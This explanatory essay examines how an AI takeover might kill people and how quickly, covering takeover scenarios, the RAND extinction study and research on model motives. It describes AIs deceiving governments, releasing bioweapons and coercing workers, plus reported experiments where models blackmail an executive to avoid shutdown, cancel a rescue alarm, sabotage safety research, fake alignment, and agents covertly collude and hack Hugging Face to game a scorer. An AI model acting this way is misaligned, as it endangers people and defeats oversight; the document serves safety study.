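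The comparison with airliners is also weak, because a crash is over in seconds, while a famine or a plague gives people time to move, hoard food and adapt. Such disasters often kill an intermediate share of the population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the Irish famine of the 1840s killed about an eighth of Ireland's. The critic's argument is stronger for the final outcome, because those disasters ended and an industry that keeps doubling would not. Even then, the last survivors could die years after most of humanity.

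If the critic is right that people would fight, most deaths would come earlier than the heat and famine estimates imply. But each death wouldn't necessarily be quicker, since a failed resistance could bring on the same famine sooner.

### What would give days, months or decades

Each row of the table assumes that the AI doesn't kill people deliberately and does nothing to protect them. Every row except the second also assumes that people can feed themselves until the expansion prevents it. The times are rough estimates of how long it would take from the start of the expansion until most people are dead.

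| Assumption | Main cause of death | Time until most people are dead |
|---|---|---|
| Industry doubles every one to three days | Heat | Three to eight weeks |
| The AI immediately stops supplying people with food, fuel and fertiliser | Hunger and disease | Six months to two years |
| Energy use on Earth doubles every month | Failed harvests, then heat | A little over a year |
| Energy use doubles every year after Binder's slow start | Failed harvests, then heat | About 15 years |
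| Energy use doubles every three years | Failed harvests, then heat | About 30 years |
| Industry moves to space early and doubles every year | Lost sunlight and famine | About 40 years |

The scenario in the second row needs the fewest new inventions. An AI would only have to control what today's economy produces and use none of it for people. It wouldn't need robots made from living tissue, fusion power or a swarm around the sun. No scenario in the table kills most people within days, and an AI would have to kill people on purpose to do it that quickly.

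## Scenarios and feasibility studies

Several writers have imagined how an AI might deliberately kill people, in stories that follow it from the laboratory to the end of human control. The stories differ widely in how long people take to die and what their lives are like until then. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have studied whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do so.

### Most people dead within hours

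*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario and has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company and a Chinese one each build a misaligned superhuman AI. In 2029 the AIs arrange a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a single successor, Consensus-1. The public believes Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves the two AIs that designed it.

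Nobody can stop Consensus-1 after that, yet it leaves people alone for months because gathering more power improves its odds. During those months, doctors can cure most diseases, poverty has ended, and most people conclude that developers have solved alignment. By early 2030 the AI's factories have filled the zones that governments gave it, along with large parts of the ocean. It builds around people for about three months, then decides they are in the way. It infects nearly everyone with dormant biological weapons and triggers them, killing most people within hours. Drones kill the few who were in bunkers or on submarines.

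In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. They remark in a footnote that this arguably means only a few people died. Redwood Research, however, would count people as dead if their scans are never run.

*AI 2027* follows Yudkowsky's reasoning about an AI that hides and then strikes everywhere at once, but its plot doesn't depend on machines that kill in a single second. The motive is indifference, since the AI whose goals shape the outcome cares about what people want roughly as much as most people care about what insects want.

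### Deaths over months or years

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a slower scenario in their book. Their AI, Sable, starts a years-long plague while it is still too weak to do without people. Enough people survive to keep industry running while robots take over the jobs of those who died.

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer describes a faster and more violent scenario in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*. His AI, U3, would prefer a less violent plan, but it is racing against rival AIs that grow stronger every day. It forges messages to start a war between the United States and China, lets them use up most of their long-range missiles, and then releases several engineered diseases. Shops are empty within days, and within a month most people who had been working from home have stopped working.

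When a fifth of humanity is dead, U3 offers vaccines and disease-resistant crops to any government that surrenders. Russia accepts, and the United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities. Roughly six months after the first cases, only 3% of people, about 250 million, are alive. Many of them have found ways to filter their air but have nothing to eat.

U3 needs human workers, so before the attack it picks out criminal gangs and cult leaders it can manipulate and sends them vaccines or protective suits. They then work in its hidden bases under cameras and microphones, and anyone who whispers about rebellion disappears by the next morning. This lasts about five years, because robots don't outnumber human workers until 2031. U3 could then kill the survivors, but it still cares slightly about people, so it houses them in glass domes with gardens and robot servants. Some learn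 to have fun again, while others never recover from their grief.

Clymer's ending illustrates Christiano's argument about small preferences. U3's slight concern for people is enough to save the last 3% once sparing them takes very few resources. It does not save the other 97%, who die while U3 still has enemies.

### Losing control without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence to AI without an attack or a plot. It argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles better, that reason disappears. Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent, since rulers who don't depend on taxes can more easily ignore their citizens. Voters could try to resist, but AI-run companies would be lobbying their governments and AI-made media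 would be shaping their opinions. Losing influence in one area would make it harder to recover it in the others.

A gradual loss of control might not be a takeover in the strict sense, because no single AI needs to seek power. Nobody could say exactly when people lost control. They might go on living comfortably for generations, or they might become destitute. If they earned nothing and could not tax the machines, companies run by AIs might eventually outbid them for land and energy, leaving them unable to buy food.

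Humanity could die out this way without anyone dying early. A reader of AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, joked that AIs were already gently driving humanity extinct by making life so absorbing that people stop having children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the population would fall from eight billion to about eight million. Redwood Research looks no further ahead than that, so it would not count this decline as extinction.

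| Story | Delay between AI control and the first deaths | How long the deaths last | What kills people | What happens to survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | At least several months | Hours for most people | A planned biological attack, then drones | None survive, but the AI keeps brain scans |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Deaths come first | Years | Plague, then the AI's industry | None survive |
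| Clymer | Deaths come first | About six months for 97% of people | Disease, hunger and war | Years of supervised work, then life in domes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No clear moment of control | Perhaps no early deaths | Possibly poverty | They live without power, in comfort or in want |

Much of the difference comes from whether the AI kills before or after it has won. Consensus-1 has already won when it attacks, so it has time to prepare a killing that takes only hours. Sable and U3 kill in order to win, before they can do it quickly, and people suffer far more as a result.

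### What a story can establish

A scenario can show that each event in a sequence could follow from the one before, given what people know about technology and politics. Many people dismiss the danger because they can't picture how an AI would win, so this is worth showing. Clymer was tempted to end his story once its AI, U3, had an overwhelming advantage, but he finished it partly to settle his own doubts about whether it could happen.

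A scenario can't show how likely its events are. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. But many other paths could lead to the same ending, so the low probability of one story is not evidence that takeover is unlikely.

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how governments and companies would respond, and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues still compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war. *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to 2026 than after it. The AI kills people in 2030, in the least supported part of the scenario.

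The plague in Clymer's story begins in June 2026, and no such plague occurred. This hardly counts against him, since he said that the story wasn't a prediction and that his guesses about an AI's tactics were "probably wildly off". The story's dates are also inconsistent, because the war begins in July but is supposed to precede the June plague by two weeks.

Most of the evidence people offer for these stories concerns the early events. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a video based on Sable and changed the plot in several ways. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists research relevant to the story's realism, including experiments in which AIs resisted shutdown or seemed to notice that researchers were testing them. One item concerns biological risks, but none of the research listed could show whether people would die over hours or years.

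All these AIs also have abilities that today's systems lack. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't make humanity lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

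### Could an AI kill everyone?

The RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explained in *Scientific American* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. The team then tried to disprove it by working through scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

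*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not reach all usable farmland. Billions of people might die, but some would survive.

Disease was harder to dismiss as a route to extinction. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to track them down. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they could not tell whether disease was likely to cause extinction but could not rule it out.

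Climate change was the clearest threat the team found. Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries, and the team thought that an actor who secretly made enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the team described this as a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, but said it was unclear what an AI would contribute. Deaths from heat and failed harvests would take much longer than hours.

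Survivors are the main obstacle to a quick extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. By one outside estimate, the chance of extinction exceeds 50% only if more than 99.999% of people die, leaving fewer than 80,000.

An AI could therefore kill nearly everyone in a week and still need years to kill the rest. If 800,000 survivors lived in groups of 50, and the AI found and killed ten groups a day, it would need more than four years to finish. *AI 2027* covers this stage in half a sentence, in which drones kill the survivors.

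The AI might not have to find every group of survivors itself. RAND's researchers noted that it could combine several methods, and that a small population without an economy would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The survivors would face prolonged hardship and fear, even if almost everyone else had died quickly.

The study lists four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
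- control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if any of the four requirements were missing. He also says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable for the three dangers they studied, but it doesn't cover an AI whose growing industry makes the Earth unlivable. Such an AI could cause extinction without having it as a goal, and fleeing to the poles would give people only a few more years.

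Critics at a nonprofit that works on existential risk thought RAND had asked the wrong question, because an AI doesn't need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took power in a similar way would have no deadline, so it could then kill people by any method and at any speed.

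The critics are right that RAND's findings provide little evidence about whether an AI could take over, but their reply also weakens the case for a quick death. If people have already surrendered their weapons and computers, the AI has little reason to kill them all in a day, and it can put off the minor task of finding the last isolated groups. They might die a century later or live out their lives under its rule.

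### An AI that still needs people

RAND's fourth requirement is that an AI must be able to run without human maintainers. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, makes a separate argument based on this requirement. Responding to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone falls dead within the same second, he argues that the AI would soon stop running, because killing everyone would destroy the system that maintains it.

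AIs run on electricity, and people operate the power stations and replace the parts that break. Their chips last about five to seven years. To make new ones, chip factories need specialised suppliers in many countries. The factories' engineers also rely on skills that they learn from each other and rarely write down. Other companies have found these skills difficult to copy, and an AI with excellent robotic hands would still have to learn them.

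Heninger answered several objections. A very intelligent AI might work out how to do all of this by reasoning alone, but it would be risking its entire future on skills it had never tested. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip industry much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could enslave or persuade the experts, but it would need the cooperation of everyone in the world with the relevant skills. An AI that didn't mind dying could ignore these problems, but it would have no long-term goals and so less reason to seize the world's resources.

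If Heninger is right, an AI that took power without a large robot workforce would need people for years, and it would have to get them to work by pay, deception or force. The stories include all three. In *AI 2027*, people who have lost their jobs rush to build the AI's factories in 2028 because the wages are enormous. The AI directs every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and the workers don't know it is misaligned. Clymer's recruits believe at first that they are helping to create a better world, but they live under total surveillance.

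An AI that hadn't yet revealed its aims would have good reason to pay and deceive workers rather than coerce them, because contented workers are less likely to sabotage power stations. Pay would work less well after an open attack. Workers who knew that the AI had killed their families, or who expected to be killed once robots could replace them, would have strong reason to wreck its equipment. The AI could respond with surveillance, hostages and punishment.

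Forced labour is one of the more plausible forms of prolonged suffering, because it requires no cruelty and no strange goal. The AI would keep people alive and working for as long as their work was worth the food they ate. It would have no such reason to feed children, the old, or adults whose skills it didn't need, except to keep the workers obedient. Forced labour would probably end within years, since human workers are unreliable and an AI would try to replace them as soon as it could.

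One commenter agreed with Heninger that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but said the interesting question was how much longer. The commenter thought Heninger had overlooked obvious ways for an AI to reduce its problems. One is to prepare before attacking, as Consensus-1 does. By 2030 it has a robot economy covering much of the planet, approved by governments it deceived, and people who have noticed the factories believe they are for human benefit.

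An AI could also survive on much less than the present economy. If its chips last five years or more, it doesn't need a chip factory on the day it attacks. It could stockpile chips, switch most of them off, and run the rest from a few well-defended power plants maintained by robots. It would then have several years to learn chipmaking by trial and error. This would still be risky, but much less risky than losing everything at once.

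If Heninger is right, an AI could build up its own industry before it acts against humans, in which case people may live fairly well until they die suddenly. Or it could act early and keep some people working, in which case many others may die slowly.

### How many robots there are

In late 2026, robots were still far too scarce to replace the human workers an AI would need. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024. Most were fixed in place and did one kind of job, such as welding car bodies. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. By comparison, the world has about 3.6 billion human workers. If everyone had died in late 2026, most power stations would have stopped within days or weeks, and no machine could have restarted them.

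In *AI 2027*, the AIs' factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Companies installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, so output would have to grow about 22-fold in four years, doubling roughly once a year. Doubling usually takes three years, but Denain and Rivière thought wartime demand could cut that to between 10 and 16 months for some types of robot. The story's figure is therefore possible only if governments build robots as urgently as they would build weapons. In the story they do, because the AIs have convinced each country that the other is arming.

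Suppose an AI needed the equivalent of 100 million workers to keep its mines, power plants and chip factories going. Starting from 4.7 million robots, it would have to wait for between four and five doublings:

| Time for the number of robots to double | Time until 100 million |
|---|---|
| Three years | About 13 years |
| 16 months | About six years |
| 10 months | Under four years |

The 100 million figure is only an illustration, and the first few million robots are not versatile enough to do most of this work. An AI content with a small base could manage with far fewer. But the table gives some idea of how long people might remain useful to an AI that took over soon.

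AI software has improved much faster than the supply of robots has grown, so an AI might become able to seize power long before it can do without human workers. That would lengthen the period in which it might force people to work. Faster progress in robotics would shorten that period, but it would also allow an AI to kill everyone sooner without endangering itself.

### Would a sudden attack succeed?

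Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario's race ending makes killing people much too easy. He did not dispute that superhuman AI might be dangerous, but he objected that Kokotajlo and colleagues let the leading AI gain almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, doctors can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029.

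He listed some defences that people are already developing. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of airborne disease to a quarter. Tests that warn people within hours of infection might cut it to a third of that, and a modest boost to the immune system might divide it by another 1.5. Together, these would reduce the spread 18-fold. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. With all three defences, that person would infect at most one other person, and the outbreak would die down. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar genetic material would also make it hard for any infection to reach the whole world unnoticed.

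Buterin admitted that these defences wouldn't stop every weapon in the story, but he thought the remaining weapons couldn't give the AI a sudden, clean victory. He also acknowledged that people wouldn't win cleanly, and that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous. He saw deterrence as the main benefit of good defences. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so even a fair chance that it would partly fail might persuade it not to attack.

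He named three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. None of these holds in the race ending, where Consensus-1 has no rival and has captured governments and the media. Buterin could fairly answer that this supports his view that people should avoid creating one dominant AI. His argument is a better objection to the claim that any misaligned AI could kill everyone in an afternoon than to the story's account of what an AI could do after several years of unchallenged control.

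Better defences would make quick extinction less likely, but some deaths would be no less painful. If an attack killed half of humanity and the survivors knew who was responsible, a war would follow.

### A long war

A war with an AI would end almost immediately if either side had an overwhelming advantage. A long war requires an AI of limited strength that people can hurt but not destroy. Such an AI might attack anyway because it expected its developers to erase it or a stronger rival to appear soon.

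People would find it hard to destroy such an AI completely. By one estimate, the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Destroying a data centre would not help much if other copies were running elsewhere, some without the computer owners' knowledge. The AI could rent land and computers from people it paid, deceived or threatened. It might hold territory with enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack, as some small countries do today.

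The AI would also have trouble finishing off its enemies, because it would depend on power lines, chip supplies and human helpers that people could attack. In Clymer's story the fighting goes on for months after the plague begins. The AI spreads decoy bases across the continents and keeps moving the real ones, while armies use up missiles and aircraft that nobody can replace.

Most victims of a worldwide war against an AI would probably die from disease and hunger rather than in the fighting. The International Rescue Committee estimated that war in the Democratic Republic of Congo and its aftermath caused 5.4 million deaths between 1998 and 2007, nearly all of them from disease and hunger. Other researchers thought the total was too high, but they agreed that far more people died from the effects of the war than from violence. Those deaths took place over nearly a decade, when other countries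 could still send food and medicine, and in a worldwide war there might be nobody able to do that.

People would also do much of the damage themselves. The surest way to weaken an AI is to cut off its electricity and communications, but hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries depend on them too. Governments would have to decide how many of their own citizens to put at risk to shut down another data centre. They might also turn on one another, as they do in Clymer's story when Russia surrenders. An AI could encourage this by offering food or medicine to any country that changed sides.

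A war like this could end with one side collapsing or with a settlement, since an AI that isn't sure of winning has a reason to bargain. The AI's greatest weakness would be its dependence on electricity, because every copy would stop without it. People lived without electricity for most of history, but they couldn't grow and transport enough food for eight billion without it, so a blackout long enough to defeat the AI could starve a large part of humanity.

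## What present-day models show about motive

Whoever writes a takeover scenario chooses the AI's motive, but researchers can also look for motives in existing AI systems by watching what they do when their training or instructions lead them to misbehave. Some systems have written that they want to kill or enslave people. Others have shown little sign of ill will but have blackmailed a fictional executive or broken into a real company's computers because it helped them reach a goal. The statements about killing and enslaving people look like evidence of cruelty, while the blackmail and the break-in fit the indifferent AI that Soares and Yudkowsky expect.

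### Hostility from a narrow lesson

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues produced the best-known hostile replies by accident in early 2025, while studying how well language models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model then used in most versions of ChatGPT, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired an ordinary programming request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code containing an undisclosed security flaw.

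Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Betley's team tested a model trained on insecure code. The model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. It rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, which made the researchers wonder whether it really was misaligned. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but when they asked harmless questions, it said that AIs should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and told a user who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The team called this emergent misalignment because it went far beyond anything in the training examples.

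About 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o, according to *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*. The 20% figure overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

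The comparison models are more informative than the rates. Copies of GPT-4o trained on secure code did not turn hostile, and neither did copies trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Betley's team also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests, and these gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code without the educational request. The hostile models seem to have picked up what sort of assistant would slip a flaw into someone's program without telling them, since neither bad code alone nor a general loss of restraint accounts for the hostility.

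The replies don't all express the same motive. The antifreeze muffins would gain the model nothing. But when the researchers asked the model for its wish, it said it would like to kill humans who were dangerous to it, so that it would be safe and could function freely. This reply treats people as a threat to remove, which is close to Soares's argument about rivals.

Schreiber and Goldstein recorded something closer to cruelty when they asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 that had learned to write secure code answered that it would end the friendship, while a version that had learned to write insecure code answered that it would find the person, make them beg for their life and then shoot them.

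### How robust is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, using 240 unfinished sentences instead of the eight questions. GPT-4o went wrong again. Only two of the 12 open models did so consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models tended to go wrong more severely, with a correlation of 0.67. This is not reassuring, since an AI that could take over would probably be larger still.

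The hostility appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and was still behaving normally. Stopping there would have avoided the problem. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early preserved at least 90% of the skill.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The sound advice seemed to cure the model after only about 40 examples and to protect it against the second dose of bad advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared. They still reproduced the original effect, so their result doesn't show that the hostility was an illusion. It does suggest that superficial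 features of the examples can turn the hostility on or off, which would be surprising if it came from a settled desire.

A model can also seem cured of misalignment on the usual tests but still give misaligned answers to other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They also revisited models trained on insecure code in an educational setting, which had seemed harmless in 2025. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave hostile answers when the test questions also mentioned education.

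Real training data mixes a few bad examples with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked for replies formatted as code. A developer could therefore test an AI thoroughly and never come across the circumstances in which it turns hostile.

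### A villain from the training text

OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into a large number of separate patterns, many of which correspond to something a person could name. Their method had four steps:

1. Record the activity of each pattern while the model answers 44 test questions, before and after training on bad advice.
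2. Rank about 2.1 million patterns by how much more active they became, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Artificially strengthen each of these in the normal model and weaken it in the misaligned one, to see which patterns change the behaviour.
4. Find out what the remaining patterns represent by looking at the texts that activate them most.

Of the ten patterns that remained, one had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The pattern responds to the voices of morally questionable people, and Wang and colleagues call it a toxic persona. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples of the texts that activated it, including wartime airmen laughing about firing on crowds, a scheming character in fan fiction, and a man boasting about a system for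 seducing women.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was rewarded for wrong answers in one experiment. In its reasoning, it sometimes wrote that it was a "bad boy" or an "AntiGPT". The model received only a score for each answer, so it had no malicious text to imitate. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the hostile character already existed in the model and was easy to bring out.

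Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns in four open models to web text. Of a million documents, the ones linked to the patterns were stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Strengthening one pattern in Google's Gemma 3 made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Strengthening randomly chosen patterns almost never had this effect. Most of the patterns that caused misalignment involved gaining power and control and treating ethical limits as obstacles. This suggests that even a model speaking as a villain sees other people partly as obstacles.

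But training the models on the villain stories themselves did not reliably make them hostile. Doing so required training on question-and-answer pairs that another AI had written from the same material. The hostility evidently came from something about learning to answer users as a villain would.

### Is anyone behind the mask?

If bad training simply switched on a wicked character, the model should describe itself as wicked. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, using versions of Qwen 2.5 that they had trained on six kinds of bad material. They asked each version 350 sensitive questions, ten times each, and separately asked whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI fitted it better.

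| Bad material | Questions that drew a harmful answer at least once in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% of the time |
| Insecure code | 65% | Never |
| Security advice | 97% | Never |
| Legal advice | 92% | Never |

All of the versions gave harmful answers, but half described themselves as bad and half as good. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code version one of its own most harmful answers beside an invented alternative, it recognised its own only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

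The training method also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Drake and Eberstadt, who trained a model on insecure code in two ways. Training a small set of added weights brought out the hostile character, but retraining all of the model's weights on the same data did not. When they tried pushing a model away from the character during full training, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because the training overcompensated.

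All this makes it hard to say that the models hate anyone. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the models were "not coherent", because they give a nice answer one moment and a malicious one the next. If 20% of replies are hostile and each is independent, the chance of ten hostile replies in a row is about one in ten million. An AI would have to pursue its purpose far more consistently than these models do to keep people in misery for years.

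Independence is a generous assumption, though, because the 20% comes from separate conversations, and a model that starts a long task as a villain may well carry on as one. The victims would be no better off if the hostility were only an act, since an AI that controlled the power grid and was playing a tyrant would still do what a tyrant does. Whether the AI is acting or wants to cause harm matters mostly for how long the behaviour would last and how easily somebody could stop it.

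This misalignment is currently easy to reverse, at least on the surface. OpenAI's researchers brought the insecure-code model back to 0% misalignment by training it on 120 examples of secure code. The hidden triggers Dubiński found are a reason to doubt that such retraining removes all of the misalignment, and nobody could retrain an AI that had already taken over.

### Harm as a means to an end

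Anthropic's work on what it calls agentic misalignment produced a different sort of misbehaviour. It began with a safety test of Claude Opus 4. According to Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers gave the model emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional firm, usually with a stated goal, and learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon. The inbox also contained evidence that he was having an affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79% of the time.

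None of these models had been trained on malicious examples for the experiment. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that the models chose to cause harm in order to achieve their goals or keep operating. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's could be enough to trigger this behaviour. When Anthropic removed both, the models almost never misbehaved.

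The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Several acknowledged that blackmail was unethical but went ahead, reasoning that it was the most effective way to avoid being shut down. They did not rant about humans, and they mentioned the executive's feelings mainly as leverage.

In the most extreme test, the executive was trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. An automatic alarm had called for help, and the model could cancel the call, though its instructions allowed this only for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs. One reasoned that this was the logical way to stop the executive from interfering with its objective.

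A man who slowly overheats and suffocates in a locked room suffers a great deal, though nobody chose that death because it was painful. The model needed him out of the way by the end of the day, and the available way to kill him happened to be slow. This is a small example of how an AI with no wish to hurt people could still kill someone in an agonising way.

### Are these tests too artificial?

An obvious objection is that the researchers set the model up to misbehave. They put evidence of an affair and a deadline in the same inbox and left the model few other ways to pursue its goal. In fiction, a detail like the affair usually matters to the plot, so a model trained on fiction would presumably treat it as important. Anthropic acknowledged most of this. It called the server-room test extremely contrived and said it knew of no similar behaviour in real use.

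A related objection is that the models may have known that nothing was at stake. Anthropic examined this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and under 7% of the time when it wrote that it was a test. If it were only play-acting for the researchers, it would probably have blackmailed more often in the runs it called tests. But Anthropic didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else in those runs could explain both the conclusion and the blackmail.

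The tests establish that models from several companies could reason their way to seriously harming a person who threatened their goal, and that instructions not to do so reduced the behaviour without ending it. They give little indication of how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the rates come from one carefully arranged scenario.

### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that involves both hostile personas and harm as a means to an end. It was about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by gaming the test instead of doing the task. For example, a model might make a program report that it has passed its checks when it hasn't.

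MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in settings unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning in which it planned to seem more aligned than it was. In one case it reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, but told the user that its goal was to be helpful.

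When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Betley's educational examples had worked in the same way. In both cases the model's actions barely changed, but they implied something different about its character. Anthropic has since used the technique in training its commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues warn that in their smaller experiments some misbehaviour remained and appeared when prompts contained cues resembling the training instructions.

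OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but did not start to express general malice. One would expect roughly this behavior from an AI that regards its overseers as a nuisance.

This route matters more than training on insecure code because it doesn't require harmful training data. Developers routinely reward models for passing tests, and the tests often have gaps. A model that learns to exploit those gaps for a higher score could develop something like contempt for the people who check its work.

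### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, outside any planned experiment about motive. OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to test AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

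OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated with Redwood Research and reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

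Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. Within a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check their method and fail any agent that had cheated. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could cheat undetected.

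As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had. A real company suffered a break-in that lasted days because the agents were wrong about how their work would be graded.

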